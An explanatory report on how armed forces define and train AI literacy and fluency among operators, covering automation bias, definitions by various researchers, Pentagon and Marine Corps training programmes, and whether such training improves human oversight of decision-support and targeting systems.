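# AI fluency in military personnel: what it means, how it is measured, and whether training improves oversight of automated systems

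## Why do armed forces want operators to understand AI?

AI fluency in military personnel is service members' practical ability to judge an AI system's output and work well with the system on a real task. It accompanies AI literacy, which means understanding what such systems do and where they fail well enough to use and question them, without having to build them. Both matter most for operators, who use an automated system in their jobs but do not design or maintain it, such as an intelligence analyst, a supply clerk or an officer choosing targets. In the US Department of Defense, the number of people using generative AI grew from about 80,000 to well over a million in less than a year. Governments expect training to keep these people capable of oversight, which means noticing when a system is wrong and correcting, overriding or stopping it in time.

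### From doing the work to checking it

Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which give a person information or recommendations and leave the decision to that person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military tasks they can help with, including telling friendly from enemy forces, planning routes, allocating supplies, proposing courses of action and deciding which casualties need care first. Ukraine's forces use the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems to pool battlefield sensor data and draw recommendations from it.

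Without software, an analyst watching drone video of a road watches the whole feed, notices a truck, decides what kind it is and writes that down. A decision-support system draws boxes around objects and labels them before she sees them, so her job becomes confirming or rejecting the labels. This is quicker, but she gives less attention to the parts of the picture without boxes. She also has to make a new judgment about how far to trust the software on this sort of picture, with this much dust, or with a type of vehicle that was rare in its training data. Some knowledge of AI ought to help with that judgment.

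The same change is under way at Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks. It is expanding its use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its commander described a daily routine in which people check the agents' work and decide what the agents may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a human reviews all of the agents' work.

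Targeting may go further in this direction. Bloomberg journalists read an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. Their report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates each action, with a future in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The Pentagon answered that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Who initiates an action affects what operators have to be good at. When a person must start every action, a software error does harm only if someone endorses it, but if the software starts the action, an error can do harm because the operator was inattentive for a moment.

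### How reliance goes wrong

Researchers have established terms for the ways people misuse automated aids, and many of these terms predate current AI. The example of the analyst and her drone video can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants | The software mislabels one vehicle in five, and the analyst reports its labels as fact |
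| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice from an automated aid | The software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, and the analyst passes the label on |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the automated aid gave no alert | The software draws no box around a launcher under netting, and the analyst reports an empty road |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its failure rate calls for | After a quiet week the analyst stops comparing the labels with the raw video |
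| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting an automated aid's advice when following it would give better results | After one embarrassing false alarm the analyst ignores labels that are nearly always right |
| Calibrated reliance | Following an aid when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong | The analyst accepts labels in clear daylight and looks again at those made through dust |

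Automation bias usually takes the form of commission and omission errors, and it is closely related to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on automation bias and complacency and argues that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An analyst who has only the labelled video to watch may check it well enough, but if she also has to handle a radio, a chat window and a second feed, the automated task is the easy one to neglect. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not cure it.

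Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

Calibrated reliance means knowing which of the software's outputs to doubt, rather than placing a moderate amount of trust in all of them. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right, and a cautious analyst rejects 20 of the labels, picked more or less at random. She will accept about 64 correct labels, and reject about 16 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. If rejecting a correct label produces a mistake and rejecting a wrong one repairs a mistake, she ends up right about 68 times. General wariness can therefore do worse than accepting every label, which would have made her right 80 times. Teaching operators which labels to doubt is a good deal harder than warning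 them that AI makes mistakes.

### Why a reliable aid can hide its errors

Better software only partly reduces the need for operators to understand AI, because their checking tends to get worse as the aid gets better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly very high than with one whose accuracy swung between high and low. People who see an aid fail now and then have reason to keep checking it, while those whose aid hardly ever fails learn, correctly on most days, that checking is a waste of time.

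Some invented numbers show what is at stake. The errors that get past an operator are the number of labels, times the software's error rate, times the share of errors that the operator misses:

missed errors = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose software produces 1,000 labels in a shift. If its error rate is 10%, it makes 100 errors, and an operator who sees errors constantly might catch 90, so 10 get through. If its error rate is 1%, it makes only 10 errors, but an operator who has stopped expecting any might catch 2, so 8 get through. The better software still gives a slightly better result, so this is not a reason for armies to buy worse software. But in this example the operator catches only 20% of the better software's errors, compared with 90% of the worse software's, so a commander who regards the operator as the safeguard for the better software is relying on very little.

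The habit of not checking becomes dangerous if it persists when conditions change. If good software is moved to a new theatre, or the enemy puts out decoys, e might rise to 20%. The same operator, still catching a fifth of the errors, would then let 160 through. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, warns commanders that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that enemy deception can skew the data they work on. These failures may be hard to notice because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, AI errors now tend to be plausible but false outputs rather than crashes or blank screens.

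### Two kinds of tool, in very large numbers

The American armed forces have rolled out two very different AI products widely enough to make these concerns practical.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian staff and contractors. It now offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). The next day Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of up to 2 million users a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) put the figure slightly higher. These weekly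 figures exceed Mazol's total for all users to date, perhaps because he had an older count or because the two men counted different groups of people. On either man's figure, use has grown more than twentyfold from the 80,000 or so people who had generative AI before.

Military personnel use GenAI.mil mostly for office work. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gives OpenAI's list of intended tasks, which are summarising policy documents, drafting contract papers and writing internal reports and compliance checklists. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the platform for memos, slides and award packages, while some officials worried about invented answers and the handling of sensitive information. The ChatGPT version is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, as Oliverio noted in *The military's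 ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), and Mazol says the department will extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

The targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir developed. It gathers intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one place (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). From the same screen, users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. Since October, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts.

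Maven also reduces the number of people who look at each target. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which twenty people using Maven performed about as well as the more than two thousand in the targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led war in Iraq that began in 2003. With far fewer people in a position to notice a mistake, more depends on each person's judgment.

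These users do not all need the same training. If a chatbot invents a regulation, the clerk who asked for the memo can usually look it up, and failing to check usually leads to embarrassment, lost money or a delayed award. If Maven presents the wrong building as a military site, the operator may have only minutes to decide and nothing to check it against except the sensor feeds that misled the software. A mistake can kill the people inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reported that civilian harm rose as the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the early AI had reduced harm. The timing does not prove that the software was to blame, but it offers little support for assuming that such tools make strikes more careful by themselves. Skill with one product also may not carry over to another, since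 learning to spot a made-up citation does not teach someone to spot a mislabelled vehicle.

The distinction between the two products is becoming less clear. Stanley says that the department now also uses Maven for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data, and the Marines file their routine situation reports through it. So not all of Maven's 100,000 users choose targets.

### The premise in policy

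Governments have committed themselves to the view that training protects human judgment. The clearest statement of this view is in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under its training provision, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train personnel who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision therefore covers commanders as well as operators. Its reasoning depends on three steps, any of which could fail: training must produce understanding, understanding must improve judgment, and better judgment must reduce automation bias.

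Diplomats at the United Nations have been less specific about the remedy. In May 2025, the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons produced a provisional text that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Training would count as such a measure, but so would a better screen layout or a check by a second person. The phrase "as much as possible" implies that some of the bias will remain.

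The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it makes training, doctrine and procedures conditions for fielding a weapon, alongside hardware and software testing. People who authorise or operate these weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, according to the announcement by the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense). Horowitz explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe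 it does. The human judgment may come well before the weapon fires, which makes it more important that the person exercising it can foresee what the weapon will do.

The directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the systems most operators now use. On a plain reading, it leaves out GenAI.mil and probably Maven, which informs a decision to strike but does not deliver the strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should be changed accordingly. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 created an opportunity to make that change. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that fell in early September, and ordered a review every year thereafter.

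CSET goes further than any of these documents. It recommends thorough training in what a decision-support system can and cannot do, plus an examination and a formal qualification for operators involved in lethal operations.

This reasoning assumes that training can counter automation bias, and researchers disagree about that. Kahn and colleagues call the bias primarily a human-factors and training issue. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments available in 2010 and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, in novices or in experts, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The two positions may be closer than they look, because reducing a bias is much easier than preventing it, and "training" can mean anything from a slide about the limits of AI to weeks of practice with a system deliberately made to fail. Still, if the 2010 conclusion holds for today's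 tools, armed forces are relying on a safeguard that does not work. It therefore matters whether training makes operators better at catching a machine's mistakes and, if so, which kinds of training do.

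## What do "AI literacy" and "AI fluency" mean?

Judging whether training works requires deciding what it should produce, and researchers have not agreed on that. Some use "AI literacy" to mean knowing how AI works and "AI fluency" to mean being good at working with it. Others use either term to cover both, and one group of Army researchers treats literacy as one of many factors that might make someone fluent.

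In a hypothetical case, a sergeant in an intelligence section takes an online course on machine learning and passes the quiz. He can explain what training data is and why chatbots sometimes make things up. The next morning he asks a chatbot to summarise forty patrol and engineering reports. According to the summary, a bridge on the planned route can carry armoured vehicles, but the engineers had reported that it could not. The sergeant skims the summary, finds it clear and forwards it to the planners. Whether he still counts as AI-literate depends on which definition is used.

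### Civilian definitions of AI literacy

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) gives a definition that later authors still quote. It says an AI-literate person can "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and collaborate with AI effectively, and use it as a tool at work, at home and online. Long and Magerko leave out programming because, they argue, most people who deal with AI will never need it and requiring it would keep many learners out. The definition therefore suits operators, although it was intended for non-technical learners of all kinds, including schoolchildren.

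The definition lists only things a person does, and knowledge is mainly a means of doing them. For example, Long and Magerko want people to know which problems AI handles well so that they can decide when to use it and when to rely on human skill.

Long and Magerko based their account on a review of 150 documents. Only 18 papers and 8 projects dealt with teaching AI to non-technical people, so they also drew on university syllabuses, textbooks, ethics papers and opinion polls. Their account is a well-organised collection of expert opinion about what people should know, but it is not evidence that people who know these things make fewer mistakes with AI. They call it the start of a conversation. Parts of it are also out of date. In 2020 they listed creativity and the transfer of knowledge among the things people mostly did better than AI, and a learner who memorised that list would misjudge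 today's systems.

A 2021 review by Ng and colleagues divided AI literacy into four aspects, as summarised in *Defining and Modeling AI Technical Fluency for Effective Human Machine Interaction* (Campbell, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023): knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and AI ethics. Ng and colleagues matched knowing and understanding to the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a hierarchy of learning goals that teachers use, so someone who only understands AI is at an early stage of AI literacy. Other writers have taken a narrower definition from the same review, in which AI literacy means only understanding the basic techniques and concepts behind AI products.

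The most detailed civilian account is a 2024 review by Marc Pinski and Alexander Benlian, reprinted in Pinski's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2024). They found 341 articles, ended up with 68 relevant ones and tabulated ten different definitions. They define AI literacy as proficiency in several subject areas of AI that enables people to use it purposefully, efficiently and ethically. They distinguish five kinds of proficiency (knowledge, awareness, skills, competencies and experience) and six subject areas (AI models, data, interfaces, tools, the human and social setting, and matters such as ethics that cut across the rest). Any kind of proficiency can be paired with any subject area, which gives thirty combinations. A quiz on machine learning covers perhaps two of them, knowledge of models and knowledge of data.

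Pinski and Benlian also explain why people need a separate literacy for AI. Users of older software could assume that it would behave the same way tomorrow as today, and that they would know when they were using it. But software that learns can change its behavior, and people may not realize they are using software when it talks like a person.

They deliberately leave out attitudes towards AI, trust in it and the intention to use it. This is sensible if the aim is oversight, since a person can like AI and use it constantly without being good at catching its mistakes. They also argue that different users need different kinds of literacy. The groups they found in the literature include teachers, doctors, librarians, journalists and construction workers, but not soldiers.

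### The Army-funded model of fluency

Campbell and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and the US Army Research Laboratory, set out to define AI fluency rather than literacy in research sponsored by the Army. They draw an analogy with language, in which a literate person can read and write and a fluent person can also express something new. They similarly define AI literacy as the ability to use a tool, and AI fluency as understanding it deeply enough to create something new with it. They concede that there is no clear line between the two.

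Their working definition of "AI technical fluency" is a set of competencies and attributes that let people learn and use AI-based systems "effectively and creatively". In the abstract, they describe AI fluency skills more plainly as those that let a person evaluate AI effectively and work with it successfully. That is very close to what Long and Magerko called literacy three years earlier.

The paper's best illustration is a driver who uses Google Maps. She reaches her destination most of the time, which may show that she is literate. One day the app fails on a route, and she cannot work out why because she doesn't know how it gathers its data. She is not fluent, but nobody could tell on most days because the app usually works.

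The model is a diagram that runs from causes to effects. The left side shows four groups of traits that should make people more fluent. A general understanding of AI should help them form realistic expectations. Attitudes and personality traits, such as openness to experience and tolerance of ambiguity, should make them more willing to try new technology and trust it. Adaptability should help them change their approach as the technology changes. The last group contains other cognitive abilities, including working memory and probabilistic reasoning.

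The two outcomes on the right show how fluent someone is. The first is how well the person uses a particular AI system, and the second is the person's mental model of that system, meaning their picture of how it works and what to expect from it. Campbell and colleagues want both because effective use alone can be a misleading sign of fluency. Someone may have memorised a series of steps, or have a mental model that fits only the present task, and either will fail when the task changes.

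Even an accurate mental model can go out of date. The longer abstract of *Defining and Modeling AI Technical Fluency for Effective Human Machine Interaction* says that an AI agent may change its behaviour when its environment, task or human input changes. People then have to notice the change and adapt, and some are better at this than others. An operator who was fluent with a system in March may not be fluent with it after an update in June.

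This is a useful way to organise the problem, but it is a set of hypotheses drawn from a literature review, and the paper does not test them. The diagram has a box in the middle for fluency itself, but the paper describes its contents as still to be defined. Two features of the model are also hard to reconcile with oversight. It counts a greater willingness to trust AI as a help, though the sergeant did not lack trust in his chatbot. It also includes creative use, but someone can find many new uses for a chatbot without checking any of its answers.

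Catherine Neubauer of the Army Research Laboratory and a different group of co-authors extended the idea from AI to new technology in general (Neubauer, Pollard and colleagues, 2024, *Identification of Knowledge, Skills, Abilities and Other Behaviors to Predict Technological Fluency*).

| | AI technical fluency (2023) | Technological fluency (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What a fluent person can do | Learn and use AI-based systems effectively and creatively | Get near-optimal results from new systems that learn, with little or no formal training |
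| Expected predictors | Understanding of AI; attitudes and personality; adaptability; other cognitive abilities | Disposition and motivation; cognitive abilities; social and teaming skills; adaptability; AI-relevant knowledge and experience |
| Place of AI literacy | A level of ability below fluency | One item under AI-relevant knowledge and experience |
| Signs of fluency | Effective use of a particular system and an accurate mental model of it | Good performance with an unfamiliar system |

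The largest change is the phrase about little or no formal training. Neubauer and colleagues borrow an older distinction between routine experts, who carry out procedures well in familiar conditions, and adaptable experts, who can solve unfamiliar problems. For example, a routine expert on a targeting system knows every menu, while an adaptable expert can work out what the system's replacement does badly. A fluent person also adapts the technology, by steering a learning system towards new situations and goals.

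This makes fluency partly a matter of selection. If some people pick up new systems without a course, an army can look for them and put them in the jobs where technology changes fastest, and the paper recommends considering this. It mentions spatial ability, general adaptability and video gaming experience as promising signs. It also expects training to become a bigger part of induction and continuing education. But the paper calls its list of signs preliminary and says that experiments still have to show which ones have predictive value. At least one, the belief that AI is superior, looks doubtful as a guide to good oversight. The paper notes that people who believe this are more motivated to adopt AI's advice and use it effectively, but the same belief could easily lead someone to stop checking that advice.

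### The 4D account

A very different account of fluency comes from teaching. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) defines AI fluency as the ability to work with AI effectively, efficiently, ethically and safely. Rick Dakan teaches at an art and design college in Florida and Joseph Feller at University College Cork. According to their website, they developed the framework themselves and then produced courses based on it with Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude.

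Dakan and Feller divide AI fluency into four competencies, the "4 Ds". In the one-page version they published with Anthropic, delegation means setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to use AI. Description means explaining those goals well enough to get useful results. Discernment means accurately assessing what the AI produces, and diligence means taking responsibility for what one does with it.

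The full text divides each competency into three parts. One part of diligence, which Dakan and Feller call "deployment diligence", requires people to check facts, test for accuracy and vouch for AI-assisted work before they release it. Evaluating the quality of the output comes under discernment. This distinction separates two failures that look the same to an observer. If the sergeant read the line about the bridge carefully and saw nothing odd in it, he lacked discernment and may need to learn what false summaries look like. If he never compared the summary with the reports, he lacked diligence, and more lessons on how chatbots fail may do little for him because he already knows that they fail.

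The framework came out of creative work, so it has much about realising a vision and little about enemies who feed a system false data. It also relies on people having time to check and something to check against, which operators assessing a target often lack. Dakan and Feller report more than 90,000 enrolments in the courses and completion rates about twice those typical of online courses. These figures show demand for the material but don't measure whether it improves people's judgment.

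Organisations that borrow such frameworks often use the two terms interchangeably. The Capability Institute's *AI Literacy Competency Framework* (2026), which adapts the 4 Ds for the workplace, offers to develop "fluency" despite its title. The US Department of Labor's AI literacy framework, as summarised in Alliant International University's *AI Literacy*, includes the practical skill of prompting. AACE's *GenAI Literacy*, a survey of frameworks for teachers, describes one by Bozkurt that groups "know what", "know how" and "know why" under literacy. Reserving "literacy" for understanding and "fluency" for practical ability is therefore a convenience. Anyone comparing courses or studies has to look at what each taught or measured, because the label is not very informative.

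### System literacy

All of these accounts describe one person and one AI system. Lieutenant Colonel Gwendolyn Bakx of the Royal Netherlands Air Force thinks this is too narrow. In *System Literacy* (Bakx, August 2026), an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which advises NATO air forces, she argues that operators need to understand the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisation they work in. She defines system literacy as understanding which aspects of that arrangement matter for effective, responsible and ethical performance.

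She reasons that AI moves human judgment without removing it. The operator goes from finding targets to checking what the software has found. Some judgment also moves earlier, to the people who configure the sensors and look after the data, and some moves later, to whoever can override a decision or recover from it. An operator who understands the algorithm perfectly but doesn't know where in this chain someone can still step in may notice a mistake and be unable to prevent it.

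Bakx adds that technology operates within procedures, staffing levels, workarounds and habits. She would still teach people how AI systems learn and fail, and how to spot too much or too little trust before it affects a decision. But she doubts that classroom teaching is enough, because people develop system literacy through exposure to ambiguity, time pressure and systems that don't behave as they should.

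These things plausibly matter, but the essay offers an argument without data, and its breadth is a problem. Hardly anyone in a large headquarters understands how all of it works. Bakx does not say how much of the system a corporal must understand to count as literate, and without such a limit it would be hard to pass or fail anyone.

### Would the sergeant pass?

The table applies each standard to the sergeant and suggests a test that would fit it.

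| Standard | Verdict on the sergeant | A fitting test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding basic AI concepts | Literate | The quiz he has already passed |
| Long and Magerko's AI literacy | Probably not literate | Decide which tasks suit a chatbot, then criticise its work on one of them |
| Pinski and Benlian's AI literacy | Good on knowledge, poor on the skill of interpreting output | A profile covering many cells of the grid |
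| AI technical fluency | Not shown to be fluent | Work with several systems and explain why each one fails |
| Technological fluency | Unknown, since the quiz says little about it | Work with an unfamiliar system without taking a course |
| The 4 Ds | Not fluent | Handle summaries with planted errors during a normal day's work |
| System literacy | Not literate, and his section may not be either | An exercise for the whole section |

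Long and Magerko's standard is hard to apply here because they ask people to evaluate AI technologies, and the sergeant might do that rather well. Asked about chatbots in general, he would say that they invent things, but he failed to apply this to one summary on a busy morning. The Capability Institute's scheme is more explicit, listing the passing on of AI output without reviewing it for accuracy as novice behaviour, the lowest of its five levels.

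In the Army-funded model, the quiz measures general understanding, which is one of the things that should lead to fluency, while what he did with the summary is evidence of fluency itself. Passing the quiz therefore gives some reason to expect good performance but doesn't demonstrate it. One mistake with a summary doesn't prove that he lacks the ability either, since fluent people also slip. A fair test would need many summaries, with enough true ones among them to show whether he can tell true from false.

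The true ones matter because of people like his colleague, a corporal who failed the quiz and distrusts computers. She rings the engineers about the bridge and catches the error. She is illiterate by the thin definition, but she has shown the diligence that Dakan and Feller ask for. Campbell and colleagues would still want to know what her mental model is. If she rings someone about every line of every summary, she doesn't know which lines to doubt, and the section would work faster without the chatbot.

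The choice of definition also determines what training costs and what a commander can conclude from it. An army that requires only understanding can give more than a million people slides and a multiple-choice test, then truthfully report that nearly all of them are AI-literate. That would satisfy the first step in the 2023 Political Declaration's reasoning, that training produces understanding, but leave open whether understanding improves judgment. An army that wants fluency has to build exercises with realistic errors around the tools its people use, and repeat them when the tools change. If it accepts the 2024 account, it should also spend some of the money on finding people who adapt quickly. If Bakx is right, it should examine the sergeant together with the planners who received his summary, and ask why none of them had a reason to look at the engineers' report.

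## What are operators meant to learn, and what are they taught?

Armed forces have to use definitions like these to decide who should learn what. Several American and NATO-affiliated authors have proposed ways to do this. Their proposals agree fairly well on what operators should know about AI, but give little guidance on what operators should do when the software seems wrong. Most service members get training that is shorter and more general than one would expect from the proposals.

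### The Pentagon's six groups

In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to write a strategy for educating service members in relevant occupations about AI. The curriculum had to include coding and AI design, along with AI's potential biases and weaknesses. The Pentagon's *DoD AI Education Strategy* followed in September 2020. It covered more people than Congress had asked for, including reservists, civilian staff and people in every career field, and divided them into six groups by what they do with AI.

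| Group | Typical members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Generals and senior executives | Set direction and recognise where AI could be useful |
| Drive AI | Acquisition, technical and product managers | Choose projects, obtain tools and manage the people who build them |
| Create AI | Data scientists and AI engineers | Build the tools |
| Embed AI | Technicians who work beside the users | Collect data in the field, troubleshoot and make basic fixes |
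| Facilitate AI | Product owners and interface designers | Tell developers what users need and fit the tools into working routines |
| Employ AI | Pilots, infantry, intelligence analysts, mechanics, medics, lawyers | Use the tools in their ordinary jobs |

Operators belong to the Employ AI group, which makes up most of the department's workforce. They have to understand basic AI concepts, use the tools made for them, identify questionable outputs and know how to report new requirements, but they don't have to be technical experts.

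The group's detailed learning outcomes omit the skill that matters most for oversight, identifying questionable outputs. The three outcomes are to interpret an AI application's output to inform decisions, to understand AI concepts and recognise possible future uses, and to show proficiency in working with an application and interpreting it. Interpreting an output could include doubting it, but a course could meet all three outcomes without showing students a wrong answer. The users' listed responsibilities include knowing how to request a new tool, but not how to report a mistake made by the current one.

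This is partly because the strategy's priority was to deliver AI quickly and at scale. Senior leaders and the teams that build AI would learn first. Users would get training on the strengths and limits of their specific tools once those tools arrived. Waiting was sensible in 2020, when few operators had any AI to use. The individual services would provide the training, and a central office would supply basic modules.

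The department planned to judge success by counting enrolments, completions and AI projects delivered, and by recording costs and satisfaction. It also planned to test participants before and after each programme. Those tests could have shown whether participants got better at spotting errors, but only if the tests included some. The department planned to track how many graduates went into jobs involving AI, but not how well they supervised the AI in those jobs.

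The programme began in October 2020 with a pilot for 84 acquisition and requirements staff. *An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (Cruickshank, 2023) reports that nearly three years later, the department's chief digital and AI office was still experimenting with a Lead AI course, and the Embed AI group apparently had no training. The strategy also planned to give all the service academies, including West Point, access to a military AI platform so cadets could train in a realistic environment. The strategy was supposed to guide training for five to seven years, a period that is now nearly over.

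### Later proposals

Cruickshank, a researcher at West Point, set out his own scheme in the National Defense University's journal, dividing the workforce into five layers: users, leaders and acquisition staff, technicians, "functionaries" who handle larger machine-learning jobs for their units, and experts. The more technical layers have far fewer people, because deep skills are expensive to teach and few tasks need them. He compares this with military medicine, where the Army teaches every soldier emergency first aid, puts medics in units and leaves surgery to a small number of surgeons.

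He says users need a basic idea of machine learning and the skill to detect when a system is not working properly. He argues that this skill depends on the system, since Google Maps goes wrong for different reasons than a detection model in a camera. He would add the AI instruction to the "new equipment training" that the Army already runs when it issues new kit.

The proposal is practical, but it treats AI errors much like breakdowns. An object detector that is right 95% of the time is working as designed when it mislabels one vehicle in twenty. Training in how the detector malfunctions might help an analyst notice that it has got worse since her unit moved to the desert, but it would help her less in spotting a single wrong label when the detector is performing as usual.

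*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), from the same NATO-affiliated centre as Bakx's essay on system literacy, is for commanders and staff officers. It explains machine learning without mathematics, following a model from the definition of the problem through data collection and training to testing and monitoring. It is meant to help leaders ask the right questions about a system and set realistic expectations. The risks it lists include biased data, outputs that nobody can explain, automation bias and enemy deception.

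The handbook describes current military AI as overwhelmingly narrow, with each system doing one kind of task, such as recognising objects in images. That description no longer fits all targeting tools. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, reports that US Central Command used Claude, a general-purpose model, through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. It argues that because such models do many tasks and change constantly, operators need new training to avoid trusting them too much or too little. An officer who has learned to ask what images a detector was trained on still needs to learn what to ask about a model that ranks targets and writes out its reasons.

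In August 2026, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed that the Air Force and Space Force treat technological fluency as a core part of readiness for war, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026). They recommend "stackable" certificates, which people build up over time into a larger qualification. The training would cover AI, data literacy and cyber operations, and people would take it close to when they need it. It would start with officers and warrant officers, and might later extend to enlisted and civilian staff.

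RAND's researchers also point out a lack of assessments of stackable certificates in military or government organisations. They therefore recommend pilots with measured outcomes before the services adopt certificates on a large scale. They also want the department to consider whether people have time for the training alongside their main duties, and whether certificates should count towards promotion.

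### What the proposals would require of one analyst

Suppose the analyst with the drone video is an enlisted airman, and her software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher with a confidence score of 90%. She thinks it may be a water tanker, and her report is due in ten minutes.

| Proposal | What she should know or be able to do | What would happen with this label |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 strategy | Understand basic AI concepts, interpret the label and recognise that it is questionable | She uses the label to inform her report, ideally after training on this detector |
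| Cruickshank | Know how this particular detector tends to fail | She recognises a known weakness and may alert a technician, who can test the model on new images |
| JAPCC handbook | Little is required of her directly, since the readers are commanders and staff | Her commander asks what data the detector learned from and how it performs in this region |
| RAND | Nothing at first, since the certificates start with officers and warrant officers | A certified officer may supervise her; she might get a certificate later |

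The 2020 strategy, Cruickshank and the handbook agree on most of what an operator or her commander should know: that the tool has limits, that its performance depends on data and that its output can be wrong. RAND's certificates would also include AI and data literacy. None of these proposals requires an operator to build a model.

She still needs to know whether to delete the label, report both possibilities, ask for another pass by the drone or call her supervisor. She also needs to know how much doubt justifies each of these, and whether a score of 90% should make her less willing to disagree with the software. A unit could require an analyst to confirm every launcher label on the raw video, with the software's boxes hidden, before it goes forward. If she could not confirm the label in time, she would report an unidentified vehicle.

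The right rule depends on the unit's task, because both mistakes can kill people. If an operator rejects a real launcher, it may fire on friendly troops, and if she reports a tanker truck as a launcher, an airstrike may kill the driver. A national framework can't set the right rule for every unit, but it could require every unit to have one.

She would also need to practise using it, because knowing that a detector confuses tankers with launchers is different from rejecting its label while a commander waits for the report. The 2020 strategy calls for on-the-job training, and Cruickshank recommends realistic exercises and wargames for leaders and acquisition staff. Neither describes an exercise in which instructors make the tool fail and the operator has to override it.

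Overriding the software also takes skill at the original job. The analyst has to recognise a launcher without help, and she may lose that ability if the software does most of the recognising. Wanda Jones-Heath, the Air Force department's principal cyber adviser, raised this problem for cyber operators in October 2026, saying they must keep training and practising the skills they need to work without AI (MeriTalk, *DAF Cyber Adviser*). An hour of identifying vehicles with the detector switched off may therefore do as much for oversight as an hour of lessons on neural networks, even though it would not look like AI training.

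### The Marine Corps course

The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), an order signed on 8 May, requires all active-duty and reserve Marines to complete the course by 31 December 2026. The course is online, takes about 45 minutes and only has to be taken once. People who join later have a year after their entry-level training to complete it.

Marines can take the course on a phone or a personal computer. It introduces basic concepts, practical uses and ways AI can support decisions. For the practical exercise, Marines can use GenAI.mil, or a commercial chatbot if they are on a personal device. A spokesman for the training command told Military Times (2026) that the course covers responsible use in interview-style segments with experts. He told Task & Purpose that it emphasises awareness and practical application over technical expertise.

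The course mainly aims to get Marines to adopt AI. The order's "desired end state" is that Marines will have an "intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" and so work at a faster tempo. "Risk-informed" leaves room for caution, and the Corps says it wants its wider AI education to produce Marines who use AI ethically and effectively. But the course could achieve the order's end state without making Marines any better at noticing when an AI tool cites a regulation that doesn't exist.

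The Corps records who has completed the course, and each unit can track its own Marines. The order does not mention a test or any later check on how Marines use AI. Even if nearly everyone finishes on time, the Corps won't know whether they check a chatbot's answers more often than they did before.

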